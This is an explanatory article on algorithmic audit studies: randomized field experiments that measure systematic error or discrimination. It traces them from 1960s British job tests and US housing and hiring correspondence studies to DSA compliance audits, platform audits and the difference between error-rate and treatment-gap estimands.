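# Algorithmic audit studies: randomized field experiments that measure systematic error in decision-making systems

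## What an audit study is and how it differs from other audits

An audit study is a field experiment on a system that makes decisions about people or about the things they submit. Researchers randomly assign features to controlled test cases, send the cases to the system, and compare its decisions. US government economists developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers have since used it to study employers and, more recently, advertising platforms, recommendation feeds, content rules and hiring software.

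Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021), in *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, define audit studies as "randomized trials that quantitatively estimate systematic statistical error in decision-making systems". In a randomized trial, the researchers create the cases themselves instead of waiting for them to occur. They estimate the error across many decisions, with a margin of uncertainty, so the result cannot show whether the system wronged one particular applicant. A decision-making system usually includes people and rules as well as software, such as the filter that flags an advertisement and the moderator who confirms the flag.

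### A small example

Suppose a letting agency advertises flats online and gets more enquiries than it can handle. Software sorts the e-mails, a clerk reads the ones near the top, and some of the senders are invited to a viewing. Older people in the town suspect that the agency passes them over. The decision-making system here consists of the software, the clerk and any house rules the clerk follows. The agency and all its numbers are invented.

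A research team writes one enquiry to a rental agency, politely asking to see a flat and mentioning a steady job and a sufficient income. This letter is the test item, which the system must decide on. The tester is the fictitious sender, together with the e-mail account. In other audit studies, the tester is a real person who visits the office. The letter also gives the sender's year of birth. This is the signal, because the agency cannot observe age by e-mail and has only this cue to it.

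The team picks 400 advertised flats, shuffles the list, and writes to the first 200 as someone born in 1996 and to the other 200 as someone born in 1958. Nothing else in the letter changes. The shuffling makes this an experiment. Flats differ in ways the team cannot see. One may already have a tenant, another may have an owner who dislikes pets, and a third may come up on the clerk's busiest day. If the researchers chose by hand, they might assign the older writer to more expensive flats without noticing. Random assignment spreads all these differences across both groups, including the ones nobody noticed, so only the birth year differs systematically between them.

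The younger writer receives 120 invitations from 200 letters (60%), and the older one receives 90 from 200 (45%). The team can learn very little from any single refusal, because the e-mail may have landed in the spam folder or the flat may have been let an hour earlier. Such accidents are random error. They affect both writers about equally often, and they average out as the number of letters grows. If the agency paid no attention to age, chance would produce a gap as wide as 15 percentage points in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The team concludes that it has found a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction for a kind of case and therefore does not average out.

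Calling the gap an error requires a standard for correct decisions. For the letting agency, the standard is that two enquiries that differ only in year of birth should get the same answer. Other audit studies use different standards. When Matias and his co-authors tested political advertising rules in 2018, they counted a decision as mistaken if the platform blocked an advertisement that its own written policy allowed.

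The team had only black-box access, meaning that it could send inputs and observe outputs but never saw the sorting software or the clerk's instructions. This is a great practical advantage, because the agency does not have to cooperate or even know about the study. However, the team cannot tell from the letters whether the 15 points come from the software, the clerk, or a rule that some manager wrote years ago. Matias and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study and warn readers not to take its findings as a judgement on any individual worker.

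Lawyers often use audit studies as evidence in discrimination suits. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) points out that researchers have therefore kept to coin tosses and simple percentages, in designs "so simple that even a lawyer or judge can understand them".

### Other things that go by the name of audit

People in the field use the word "audit" for different things, and Mökander (2023) reports in *Auditing of AI* that this is a widespread concern. In his own review, for example, he counts a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru among the social-science audit studies. They found that commercial software recognised the gender of lighter-skinned men far more accurately than that of darker-skinned women. But they ran a fixed set of photographs through the software and assigned nothing at random, so on the stricter definition their study is a benchmark test.

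The differences are easiest to see if one imagines several auditors arriving at the same letting agency.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor sees | Standard | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit study | The letters it sends and the replies it gets | Like enquiries get like answers | An estimated gap, here 15 points |
| Financial audit | Ledgers, invoices, bank statements | Accounting rules | An opinion on whether the accounts are reliable |
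| Compliance assurance | Policies, settings, staff explanations, some tests | The duties in a law | An opinion on whether the agency meets each duty |
| Qualitative audit | Interviews, complaints, internal documents | Broad principles, such as civil rights | A reasoned judgement with recommendations |
| Analysis of records | The agency's log of real enquiries | Equal reply rates for comparable people | A correlation between age and replies |

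Financial auditing is the oldest of these and gave the others their name. The Latin *auditus* means a hearing, and the first audits were official examinations of accounts given aloud. Mökander dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Shareholders wanted a check on the managers who ran large companies with their money. The auditor still works from the inside, with the client's books and help, and checks whether the company's records support what it has reported. A clean opinion on the letting agency's accounts would mean that the agency had reported its rents and fees accurately, but it would not show who gets to see a flat.

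Audit studies and financial audits differ in purpose as well as evidence. Mökander, drawing on the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes a financial audit as a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort, letting people with competing interests deal with each other because someone independent has checked. Social scientists who run audit studies have more often wanted to expose an injustice. Researchers who study algorithms call this stance adversarial. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes an adversarial audit as an independent one that the algorithm's maker did not commission and that may turn up something unwelcome. Who orders an audit does not determine the auditor's method. A company could commission a randomized test of its own system, and an outsider could run a study without randomization.

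### Compliance assurance under the Digital Services Act

Compliance assurance applies the practices of financial auditing to other legal duties. "Assurance" is accountants' term for an independent opinion that gives readers more confidence in someone else's claim. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, has created a lot of this work. Article 37 requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. A supplementary regulation, the European Commission's delegated act on audits, sets out the steps, methods and report templates.

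These audits examine a company's arrangements for complying. Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) opens with a report by management that lists the duties management has determined the company meets, and the accountants' assurance report follows. In the audit report that X (2025) published, the accounting firm BDO describes its task as evaluating, "with reasonable assurance", the systems and processes that X had put in place to comply.

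*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how auditors worked, based on the first-year reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. All four follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than the audit of financial statements. The standard gives auditors five ways to gather evidence: inspecting documents, samples of code or system settings; watching staff carry out a procedure; questioning managers; obtaining confirmation from third parties; and repeating a procedure themselves. The Commission's rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no thresholds, so much depends on the auditor's judgement.

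The accounting firm KPMG's 2024 report on TikTok shows how much these tools can establish. Article 27(3) of the DSA requires platforms to let users choose between a recommender system's options and change their choice at any time. KPMG had to judge whether changing the options altered what TikTok recommended, but wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" TikTok had made to its recommender systems over the period. To check for advertising that exploits sensitive personal data, KPMG tested whether TikTok's moderation system blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords. This did not show whether an advertiser could reach the same people through their behaviour. KPMG gave no verdict on the general duty to protect minors because the Commission already had proceedings open against TikTok.

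EY, another firm, used a different method to audit YouTube under the same Article 27(3). Its auditors inspected the recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that a user's choice influences the main parameters of the system. Of the audits Solarova and her co-authors quote, this comes closest to an experiment. But feeds change from hour to hour even when the settings don't, so without a comparison group the auditors couldn't tell how much of the change came from the setting. Solarova and colleagues also point out that the audit doesn't measure how large the influence was. An audit study of the same duty would create a few hundred accounts with matching histories, switch the option for a randomly chosen half, and measure how much the two groups' feeds diverge.

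The researchers also found that when auditors admitted they could not assess something, the platform tended to receive a negative conclusion, while claims of successful validation passed as positive even without published accuracy figures. This finding is tentative because the researchers had only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing.

According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, all of the 19 audit reports from 2024 except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In 2025, 19 of the 21 services with published reports received a negative opinion. Yet KPMG (2026) counts 79% of opinions in the second year as positive and only 6% as negative, down from 11% the year before. The two counts are compatible because KPMG's percentages evidently go duty by duty, while under the Commission's rules a single failed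 duty makes the overall opinion negative. Neither count measures how often a system decides wrongly, so the fall from 11% to 6% doesn't show that error rates fell.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) examined all 19 first-year reports for the articles on systemic risk, which oblige platforms to assess and reduce dangers to such things as fundamental rights and public health. It found that auditors mostly checked only procedure: whether a documented risk assessment existed and whether the platform had linked each risk to a countermeasure. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised members in many cases to withhold conclusions on any duty the Commission was already investigating, so four platforms received disclaimers instead of opinions on these articles. The consulting firm FTI ignored that advice and gave X negative conclusions.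 X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on these articles and hired BDO for the following year. BDO withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating.

That sequence suggests why independent access matters. An auditor who relies on the client for documents, staff and a fee is poorly placed to resist a client who wants a milder report. Researchers who only send in test items need none of these from the company, though it can still block their accounts or threaten to sue.

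Compliance audits can find problems that audit studies cannot. Article 34(3) of the DSA obliges platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. FTI could not verify that X had kept them, and Albert adds that X claimed in one instance to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but then failed to produce it. Test accounts could not have revealed this, however many were used. Compliance work can also include checking measured outcomes, as the outside reviewer of Meta's 2022 settlement over housing advertisements does. Mökander treats audits of a company's processes and audits of a system's outputs as complementary, which seems right as long as nobody mistakes a conclusion about one for a conclusion about the other.

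The newest round of reports has not removed that risk. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) observes that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. Auditors can still be strict within those bounds. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running and rejected its reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. The Commission took the next major step on TikTok in November 2026, when it issued a preliminary finding that the company had failed to analyse and limit the risk of its feed drawing users into endless videos about sadness or body image (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok may still contest this. The finding concerns a different duty from the one on user options that KPMG could not fully assess, but compliance with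 both depends on how the recommender system behaves.

### Qualitative audits

Some audits are done to understand an organisation and do not produce a measurement. Matias and colleagues cite the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 as an example. Laura Murphy, a veteran civil-rights advocate, led it until the final report in 2020. Her team consulted civil-rights organisations, examined the company's policies and decisions on matters such as hate speech, voting and advertising, and judged them against civil-rights principles. The team produced a long critical narrative with recommendations.

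An auditor of this kind can ask people why they decide as they do. At the letting agency, she might learn from the clerk that the owner once complained about an elderly tenant, and that the clerk has put pensioners' enquiries at the bottom of the pile ever since. Letters would not reveal that reason, however many were sent. But she could not say whether older people lose one viewing in a hundred or one in four because of the habit, and she would not learn of it from a clerk who was unaware of it. For this reason, researchers sometimes use one method and then the other. Matias and his co-authors took the ideas for their test advertisements partly from news stories about ads that Facebook had wrongly blocked.

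### Why records can mislead

If the agency keeps a log of every enquiry and reply, an analyst could use those records instead of inventing new enquiries, and compare the rates at which the agency has invited older and younger people. The cases would be real and could run into the millions.

Companies tend to publish only part of the log. During the 2018 US elections, Facebook and Google released archives of political ads that contained only ads the companies had labelled as election-related. Researchers could not use these archives to compare the ads a platform restricted with the ads it let through, which they must do to learn whether it blocks too many ads or blocks one party's ads more than another's.

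Even a complete log of a platform's decisions cannot show whether a difference in blocking rates comes from the platform's errors or from the ads themselves. Matias and colleagues illustrate this with two election candidates, one more competent at online advertising than the other. As an invented example, suppose each candidate submits 1,000 ads to a platform that makes no mistakes, blocking every ad that breaks the rules and publishing the rest. If the skilled campaign breaks the rules in 50 ads and the other in 200, the log will show that the platform blocked 5% of the first candidate's ads and 20% of the second's. A reader who has only the log might well conclude, wrongly, that the platform favoured the first candidate.

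Unequal skill can also hide a real bias. Suppose the clumsy campaign breaks the rules in 190 of its 1,000 ads, and the platform blocks exactly those. The skilled campaign breaks the rules in only 100 of its 1,000 ads, but the platform is biased against its candidate and blocks those 100 plus 90 of the 900 that followed the rules. In the log, both campaigns have 19% of their ads blocked, even though the platform wrongly blocked a tenth of the skilled campaign's compliant ads.

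Analysts try to correct for this problem by, for example, comparing only campaigns of the same size or with the same number of past violations. This can remove the influence only of factors that somebody recorded, and nobody records skill directly. In an audit study, the researchers write all the advertisements themselves and randomly assign which candidate each one seems to favour, so the two sides do not differ systematically in skill. However, the cases are artificial and comparatively few, so records remain the better source for how many real people a decision affected and for kinds of cases that no research team would think to invent.

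### Five designs for auditing algorithms

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed that researchers audit internet platforms as others had audited landlords and employers, and they sketched five designs in their paper. They acknowledged that some of these were audits only in a loose sense. As described there, only two of the five, the sock-puppet audit and the crowdsourced audit, let researchers assign test cases at random. The broad use of "audit" has stuck, so a paper on an "algorithm audit" may or may not report an audit study.

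In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. One precedent is SABRE, an American Airlines reservation system that listed the airline's own flights ahead of better ones. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria and weights to anyone who asked. Sandvig and his co-authors doubt that disclosure would achieve much today, because no programmer writes a line that orders discrimination by race, and what the code does depends on the data it processes. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers argued in public about what that part did. A code audit also has no test cases to randomize unless someone runs the code on data.

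In a user survey, or "noninvasive user audit", researchers ask a platform's users what they saw, or have them share their searches and results, without interfering with the platform. Users may misremember what they saw, although a browser plug-in that records the screen avoids this problem. Because the design has no random assignment, if poorer users report worse search results, the cause may be the algorithm's treatment of poor people, their older phones, or the searches they happened to make. The platform's own log has the same problem, but a user survey also has a smaller sample.

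A scraping audit uses a program that sends the platform many requests without posing as an ordinary user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to go through Netflix's web addresses and found 76,897 categories of film. Sandvig and his co-authors class the design as lacking both manipulation and randomization. That fits the cases they had in mind, but researchers could randomly vary the wording of a scraper's queries and so run a small experiment on queries. This would still not show how the platform treats different people, because the requests do not appear to come from people.

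In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run accounts, called sock puppets, that pose as ordinary users. The 2014 paper describes this design as "essentially a classic audit study", with programs in place of hired testers. Because researchers build the accounts, they can randomly assign any trait an account can signal, such as a stated age, a first name or a history of watched videos. The fictitious enquirers at the letting agency are simple sock puppets. This design gives researchers more control than any other, but it also most clearly involves deceiving the platform.

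The crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with paid or volunteer testers who use their own accounts. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five designs, largely because they expected US computer-crime law to restrict a person using a website less than a script doing the same thing. Researchers can randomize what the testers do, such as which advertisement each one submits, but not who the testers are. In their 2014 paper, Sandvig and colleagues imagine paying people all over the world to run the same searches, to see how results vary with location. But a tester in Lagos and a tester in Oslo would also differ in their phones, language settings and search histories, any of which might explain a difference in their results. Matias and colleagues therefore ask anyone planning an audit study to first separate the variables they can write into the test item, such as political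 leaning, from those for which they must recruit the right people, such as skin tone or nationality.

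## Origins in field experiments on housing and job discrimination

Riach and Rich (2002), in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace audit studies to British sociologists who tested employers and landlords in the 1960s. The American housing tests of the 1970s made the method well known. In the fifty years after the British tests, researchers replaced live testers with letters, learned to assign race and other attributes at random, and sent enough applications to measure discrimination at individual companies.

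### Live testers

Britain's first race relations law, passed in 1965, did not cover jobs or housing. The London Review of Books' *Black and White Britain* reports that Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, was willing to extend it but wanted evidence that discrimination in those areas was common. Political and Economic Planning, a research organisation, supplied the evidence by interviewing immigrants and employers and, in 1966, sending professional actors to apply for jobs.

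The actors applied to each firm in threes, all claiming equivalent qualifications. A black or Asian actor went first, then a Hungarian, then a white Englishman. Including the Hungarian let the researchers distinguish hostility to colour from hostility to foreigners. The Englishman went last so that, if the firm filled the job between visits, the delay could not exaggerate discrimination against the others.

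Of the 40 firms, 30 told the Englishman they had work. Of those 30, 27 turned away the black or Asian tester and 13 turned away the Hungarian. NZPA-Reuter's *Widespread Race Prejudice Found In U.K* reported in April 1967 that the same researchers tried 60 properties advertised for rent, and that at 45 the landlord refused the black or Asian tester or demanded a higher rent. Motor insurers refused that tester or quoted a higher premium in 17 of 20 tests.

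W. W. Daniel, who wrote up the study in 1968, could not present these figures as national rates because the researchers had deliberately chosen firms that immigrants accused of discriminating and firms that claimed not to. The tests did show that refusals were happening and that employers' assurances were unreliable. Parliament extended the law to employment and housing in 1968.

In spring 1977, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had about 300 white and 300 Black testers shop in matched pairs for homes in 40 metropolitan areas to measure discrimination nationwide. They chose the homes from newspaper advertisements, so the sample did not depend on where anyone suspected discrimination. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid and colleagues, 1979) reported discrimination against Black people in both sales and rentals. HUD paid for a second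 national study in 1989, with about 3,800 paired tests in 25 areas.

Around 1990 the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, adapted HUD's design to hiring. It first paired Hispanic men with non-Hispanic white men, then Black men with white men. The institute matched its testers on age, height and weight, trained them together, and followed each application through to any job offer. In the second study the pairs applied for 476 jobs advertised in Washington and Chicago newspapers, and white applicants were three times as likely as Black applicants to receive an offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiring Study Finds Strong Anti-Black Bias*.

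The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected that nobody could show that two matched testers were alike in everything an employer might value. The testers also knew what the study was about. The Urban Institute gave them an introduction to employment discrimination on the first day of training. A tester who expects rejection may unintentionally behave differently at the interview. Live testing was also expensive, so most studies had only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair could distort the result.

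### Letters in place of people

In 1969, the British researchers Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke answered advertisements for white-collar jobs with two written applications, one from a British-born white applicant and one from an Asian, West Indian, Cypriot or Australian applicant. This was the first correspondence study, an audit study that uses written applications from fictitious people. Identical letters would have revealed the test to employers, so the researchers instead matched the applicants on characteristics such as age, qualifications and experience. They also rotated the letter styles so that neither applicant always had the better-written letter, and printed the standard letters in their article so that readers could inspect them.

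The experiment covered 128 vacancies, 32 for each minority group. Among the vacancies where at least one applicant got a positive reply, employers preferred the British applicant to the Asian one 14 times and the Asian applicant once. Between British and Australian applicants, the split was one to zero. With so few vacancies in each group, only the Asian result was statistically significant.

Because letters cost little to send, samples soon grew. In 1977 and 1978 Michael Firth sent seven applications, each giving a different national origin, for each of 282 accounting vacancies in England, nearly 2,000 letters in all. He found substantial discrimination against Asian, West Indian and African applicants, and less against French and Australian ones.

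The British studies could signal that an applicant was Indian or Pakistani by name alone. West Indian applicants often had English names, so some researchers added that the applicant had gone to primary school in Jamaica. Researchers had the same difficulty signalling that an applicant was African American. As late as 2002, Riach and Rich did not think a name could identify a Black American applicant, and suggested listing political or cultural activities under "Interests" instead.

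### Assigning the attribute at random

In the summer of 2001, two American teams were running field experiments that handled the matching problem differently. Pager (2003), in *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, still used live testers but assigned them the attribute she was studying, a criminal record. She had four college students, two white and two Black, apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee in same-race pairs. One man in each pair told employers that he had served 18 months in prison for a cocaine offence, while his partner presented a clean record. A random draw decided who had the record in the first week, and the two men then swapped roles every week. Each tester's charm or awkwardness therefore counted equally on both sides of the comparison.

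Pager did not mail résumés because employers ask for in-person applications for the jobs that people leaving prison usually seek, and a mailed résumé would have looked odd. She also thought race was hard to convey on paper.

The white pair visited 150 employers and received callbacks for 34% of applications without the criminal record and 17% with it. The Black pair visited 200 employers and received callbacks for 14% without the record and about 5% with it. A white man who said he had been in prison did at least as well as a Black man who had not, although the difference between 17% and 14% is small enough to be due to chance.

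Pager's results are stronger evidence about the effect of a criminal record than about the effect of race. She could not swap race between testers as she could the criminal record, and the two pairs visited separate sets of employers. She assigned the employers at random, but the racial comparison still assumes that the two white men and the two Black men were alike in everything except race. She acknowledges this as one of the main limits of the design.

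Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used first names as a signal of race that they could assign. From the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, they picked names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name, and dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognise as such.

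Bertrand and Mullainathan altered real résumés from job-search websites. They used Boston résumés as templates in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, changing the schools and employers so that nobody would recognise the original job seeker. For most advertisements, they chose two stronger and two weaker résumés that suited the job. They randomly assigned Black-sounding names to one stronger and one weaker résumé, and white-sounding names to the other two. The same résumé therefore went out sometimes under the name Emily and sometimes under Lakisha, so there was no need to argue about how well two people matched.

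In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements. Employers responded to 9.65% of résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name increased callbacks by 50%, about as much as eight additional years of work experience.

The sample was large enough for Bertrand and Mullainathan to also test what affected the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The gap was no smaller among employers who described themselves as equal opportunity employers.

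### Counting the double rejections

The percentages from different studies are hard to compare because researchers disagree about how to count cases where an employer rejects everyone. The Urban Institute counted them as equal treatment. Most British researchers left them out, and Riach and Rich defend that choice. They argue that an employer who discards every application from people over 50 never chooses between the men and women among them, so those rejections provide no evidence about sex discrimination.

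The choice of method can change a result completely. The table applies both methods to three studies. "Net gap" is the number of vacancies where the employer favoured the white British or white American applicants, minus the number where it favoured the other applicants.

| Study and comparison group | Vacancies | Nobody successful | White favoured | Other group favoured | Net gap, leaving out double rejections | Net gap, all vacancies |
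|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, black or Asian | 40 | 10 | 27 | 0 | 90% | 68% |
| Jowell and Prescott-Clarke, Asian | 32 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 50% | 41% |
| Jowell and Prescott-Clarke, West Indian | 32 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 11% | 9% |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, Black-sounding names | 1,323 | 1,103 | 111 | 46 | 30% | 5% |

Bertrand and Mullainathan's data show a net preference for applicants with white-sounding names at 5% of all advertised openings, or 30% of those where the employer called at least one applicant. A job seeker can use the first figure to see how many openings the preference affects, while the second measures how strongly employers favor those applicants when they call anyone. The data can also be reported as 50% more callbacks for white-sounding names, a ratio with the advantage that openings where nobody hears back do not affect it.

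### After the callback

Written applications let researchers control almost everything the employer saw, but the fictitious applicants could not attend interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan call their outcome measure, callbacks, crude because job seekers care about being hired and about the wage. They could not convert the callback gap into a gap in hiring or wages. They also point out that newspaper advertisements are only one route to a job, and that a correspondence study cannot cover jobs people find through friends and relatives.

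Some live tests suggest that most discrimination occurs at the callback stage. In the 1990s the International Labour Office sponsored tests in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain that followed applicants from a first telephone call to a job offer. Riach and Rich report that the first (callback) stage accounted for nearly 90% of the net discrimination in each country except Germany, where it accounted for about two-thirds. But the researchers running the tests stopped each one as soon as an employer rejected either applicant. They could therefore detect discrimination at the second stage only when both applicants had passed the first, so the small remaining share does not mean that interviewers were fair.

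*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites a review by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues of more than 100 audit studies of hiring. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants to a job offer, and these showed substantial additional discrimination after the callback. A gap in callback rates therefore probably underestimates the disadvantage over the whole hiring process.

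### Whether discrimination has declined

Decades of similar experiments allowed researchers to examine whether employers had changed. In *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination...*, Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017) gathered every field experiment they could find on US hiring discrimination against Black or Latino applicants, a total of 28 experiments covering 55,842 applications. In the 24 studies since 1989, white applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants.

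The gap between white and Black applicants did not shrink over those 25 years, though there was modest evidence of a decline for Latino applicants. Such a comparison could be distorted if later studies tested different jobs or used different methods, so Quillian and his colleagues adjusted for occupation, education, gender, type of study and local labour market. The result hardly changed.

Britain has a longer series of experiments, which Anthony Heath and Valentina Di Stasio reviewed in *Racial discrimination in Britain, 1969-2017* (2019). They found no significant fall in discrimination against Caribbean applicants, or against South Asians as a whole. White minorities of European descent faced only modest discrimination throughout, as the early tests with the Hungarian actor and the Australian letters had suggested.

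*Trends in racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring in six Western countries* (Quillian and Lee, 2023) extended the comparison to 90 studies across six countries. Discrimination in callbacks had stayed level or risen slightly in most of the countries, but in France it had declined from a very high level. These figures cover only callbacks, so they would not reflect any change in how fairly employers treat applicants at interviews.

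### From enforcement to measurement

Vecchione and her co-authors see both loss and progress in the same history. In the 1940s and 1950s, before US civil rights laws protected people from discrimination, civic groups worked with researchers to document how local businesses and landlords treated Black people. The groups had few tools besides persuasion, and sometimes met with the landlords or employers afterwards to discuss the findings. Residents helped design the studies and collected much of the data themselves. Once those laws passed, audits became a way to enforce them.

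Enforcement and research were closely connected, as in Milwaukee, where a neighbourhood association sent Black and white testers to estate agents in the 1970s. One agent gave white testers listings on the south side and warned them about a "changing neighborhood" where Latino families lived. The same agent showed the Black tester listings on the west side, which had many racially integrated neighbourhoods. The association and 39 testers filed a complaint with HUD in 1977 and later sued four companies, according to PRRAC, a US policy organisation that works on race and poverty. Shortly before the association took action, the organisers of HUD's first national study had invited it to take part.

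According to Vecchione and colleagues, such partnerships faded because they took a lot of work and did little for an academic career, while journals increasingly expected tight statistical control. Correspondence studies provided that control, but they had no role for testers from the community and produced nothing like the notes that live testers wrote. One of Pager's white testers, for example, spent nearly 45 minutes on an application at a trucking company, including a maths test, and the staff raised no concerns. After a supervisor saw the completed form, with its answer about a criminal record, the secretary told the tester that the job had already been filled.

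Many later studies also sent each employer only one application, so the researchers could compare average callback rates but could not identify which employers discriminated. Vecchione and her co-authors, borrowing a phrase from the scholars Frances Cherry and Marc Bendick, say such studies report "villainy without villains". Sending each employer one or two pairs of résumés only partly solves the problem. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, 46 employers favoured the Black-sounding names, but two or four résumés per employer are too few to show that all 46 were biased against white people.

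The argument is persuasive about community involvement, but it overstates how fixed the tradeoff between control and enforcement is. Weak control also weakens enforcement, since an accused company will look for any other difference between the testers. The difficulty of identifying who discriminated also depends partly on sample size.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, an average of about 770 each, for jobs in different parts of the country. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely among companies, and the worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

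When researchers test 108 companies one by one, some will appear to discriminate by chance. Kline and his co-authors therefore used a procedure that limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged companies to 5%. With it, they identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, perhaps one of them by mistake. They also found smaller gaps at federal contractors, a pattern that Bertrand and Mullainathan had looked for but not found in their much smaller sample. In 2024, Kline and his co-authors published a report card that graded the companies by name.

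### The first online tests

The correspondence study needed little change to work on websites where people decide about one another. *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017) applied the method to Airbnb, where hosts could see a guest's name before accepting a booking. In 2015 the researchers created 20 guest accounts that differed only in name and sent requests to about 6,400 hosts in five US cities. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with white-sounding names and 42% of those from guests with Black-sounding names.

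Individual hosts still made the decisions in that experiment. Airbnb mattered because it had chosen to show them each guest's name. The platform also made the experiment cheap, since a researcher could reach thousands of small landlords from a desk.

Sweeney (2013) had already tested a system in which software took part in the decision. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* examines ads for a company that sells public records, which appeared when she searched for people's names online. Some ads were neutral, while others suggested that the person had been arrested, whether or not the company had an arrest record under that name. She searched for 2,184 names on Google's own site and on the news site Reuters.com, which carried ads supplied by Google. She used first names that earlier researchers, including Bertrand and Mullainathan, had identified as distinctively Black or white. On Reuters.com,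 a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely than a white-identifying name to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest.

Sweeney's study was not strictly a randomized trial, because the advertisements were tied to real people's names and she could not assign those names at random, as Bertrand and Mullainathan had done with résumés. She also could not tell who was responsible for the difference. The advertiser said it had given Google the same texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. Google's system learned over time which version of an ad attracted more clicks, so searchers' clicks might have produced the pattern even if neither company had intended it.

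## What counts as systematic error

Kline and his co-authors measured discrimination by comparing callback rates between two groups of applications. Matias and his co-authors audited political advertising by comparing each decision with the platform's written policy. These methods estimate different quantities, so a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Two estimands

An estimand is the quantity a study aims to estimate. To write it down, let z be the signal on a test item. At the letting agency, z = 0 if the letter gives the younger writer's birth year and z = 1 if it gives the older writer's. Y(z) is the decision the system makes when the item carries signal z, with 1 for an invitation and 0 for a refusal. Every letter has two possible decisions, Y(0) and Y(1), but the team sees only one, because sending the same letter twice would reveal the test.

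Nobody can therefore calculate Y(1) − Y(0) for a single letter. Random assignment lets the team estimate the average difference in treatment over many letters, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], by subtracting one group's invitation rate from the other's. At the letting agency, this difference is 0.45 − 0.60, or −0.15. The team needs only comparable letters and does not have to know which enquirers deserved a viewing.

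The definition refers to the signal because researchers cannot assign the trait it represents, as the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) points out for race. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, for example, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) changed the gender setting in simulated users' Google profiles. They count any resulting change in ads as discrimination, but add that many people would be comfortable with men and women seeing different clothing ads. The experiment cannot determine whether a difference is wrong.

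The other estimand is the error rate against a written rule, which is the share of test items for which Y differs from R, the decision the rule requires. Researchers must therefore know R for every item. For example, a letting agency's rule might be to invite everyone whose income is at least two and a half times the rent. A team sends the agency 400 letters, 100 for each combination of age and income. The table shows how many invitations four invented agencies might send.

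| Agency | Younger, enough income | Younger, too little | Older, enough income | Older, too little | Error rate | Difference in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| B overlooks a few older people | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 2.5% | −5 points |
| C misreads older people's incomes | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20% | 0 |
| D also has a written rule against tenants over 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | −50 points |

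Agency B makes only ten mistakes, but each one denies an older person a viewing. Agency C invites equal numbers from both age groups, although all 80 of its mistakes involve older people. Agency D never breaks its own rules, so an error rate measured against those rules does not reflect the problem.

If the rule ignores age and the two groups of letters match, the difference in treatment can be at most twice the overall error rate. Agency B is at that limit. A very low error rate therefore rules out a large gap, but a system can make any number of mistakes and still have no gap. Matias and colleagues found a similar pattern at Facebook, which wrongly prohibited 4.2% of their ads, with no evidence of political bias in the mistakes.

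Employers seldom have a written rule that settles who should get the job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied real applicants whom a commercial screening system had assessed. It had no outside measure of the applicants' quality, so it could not show whether those the system rejected would have done the work well.

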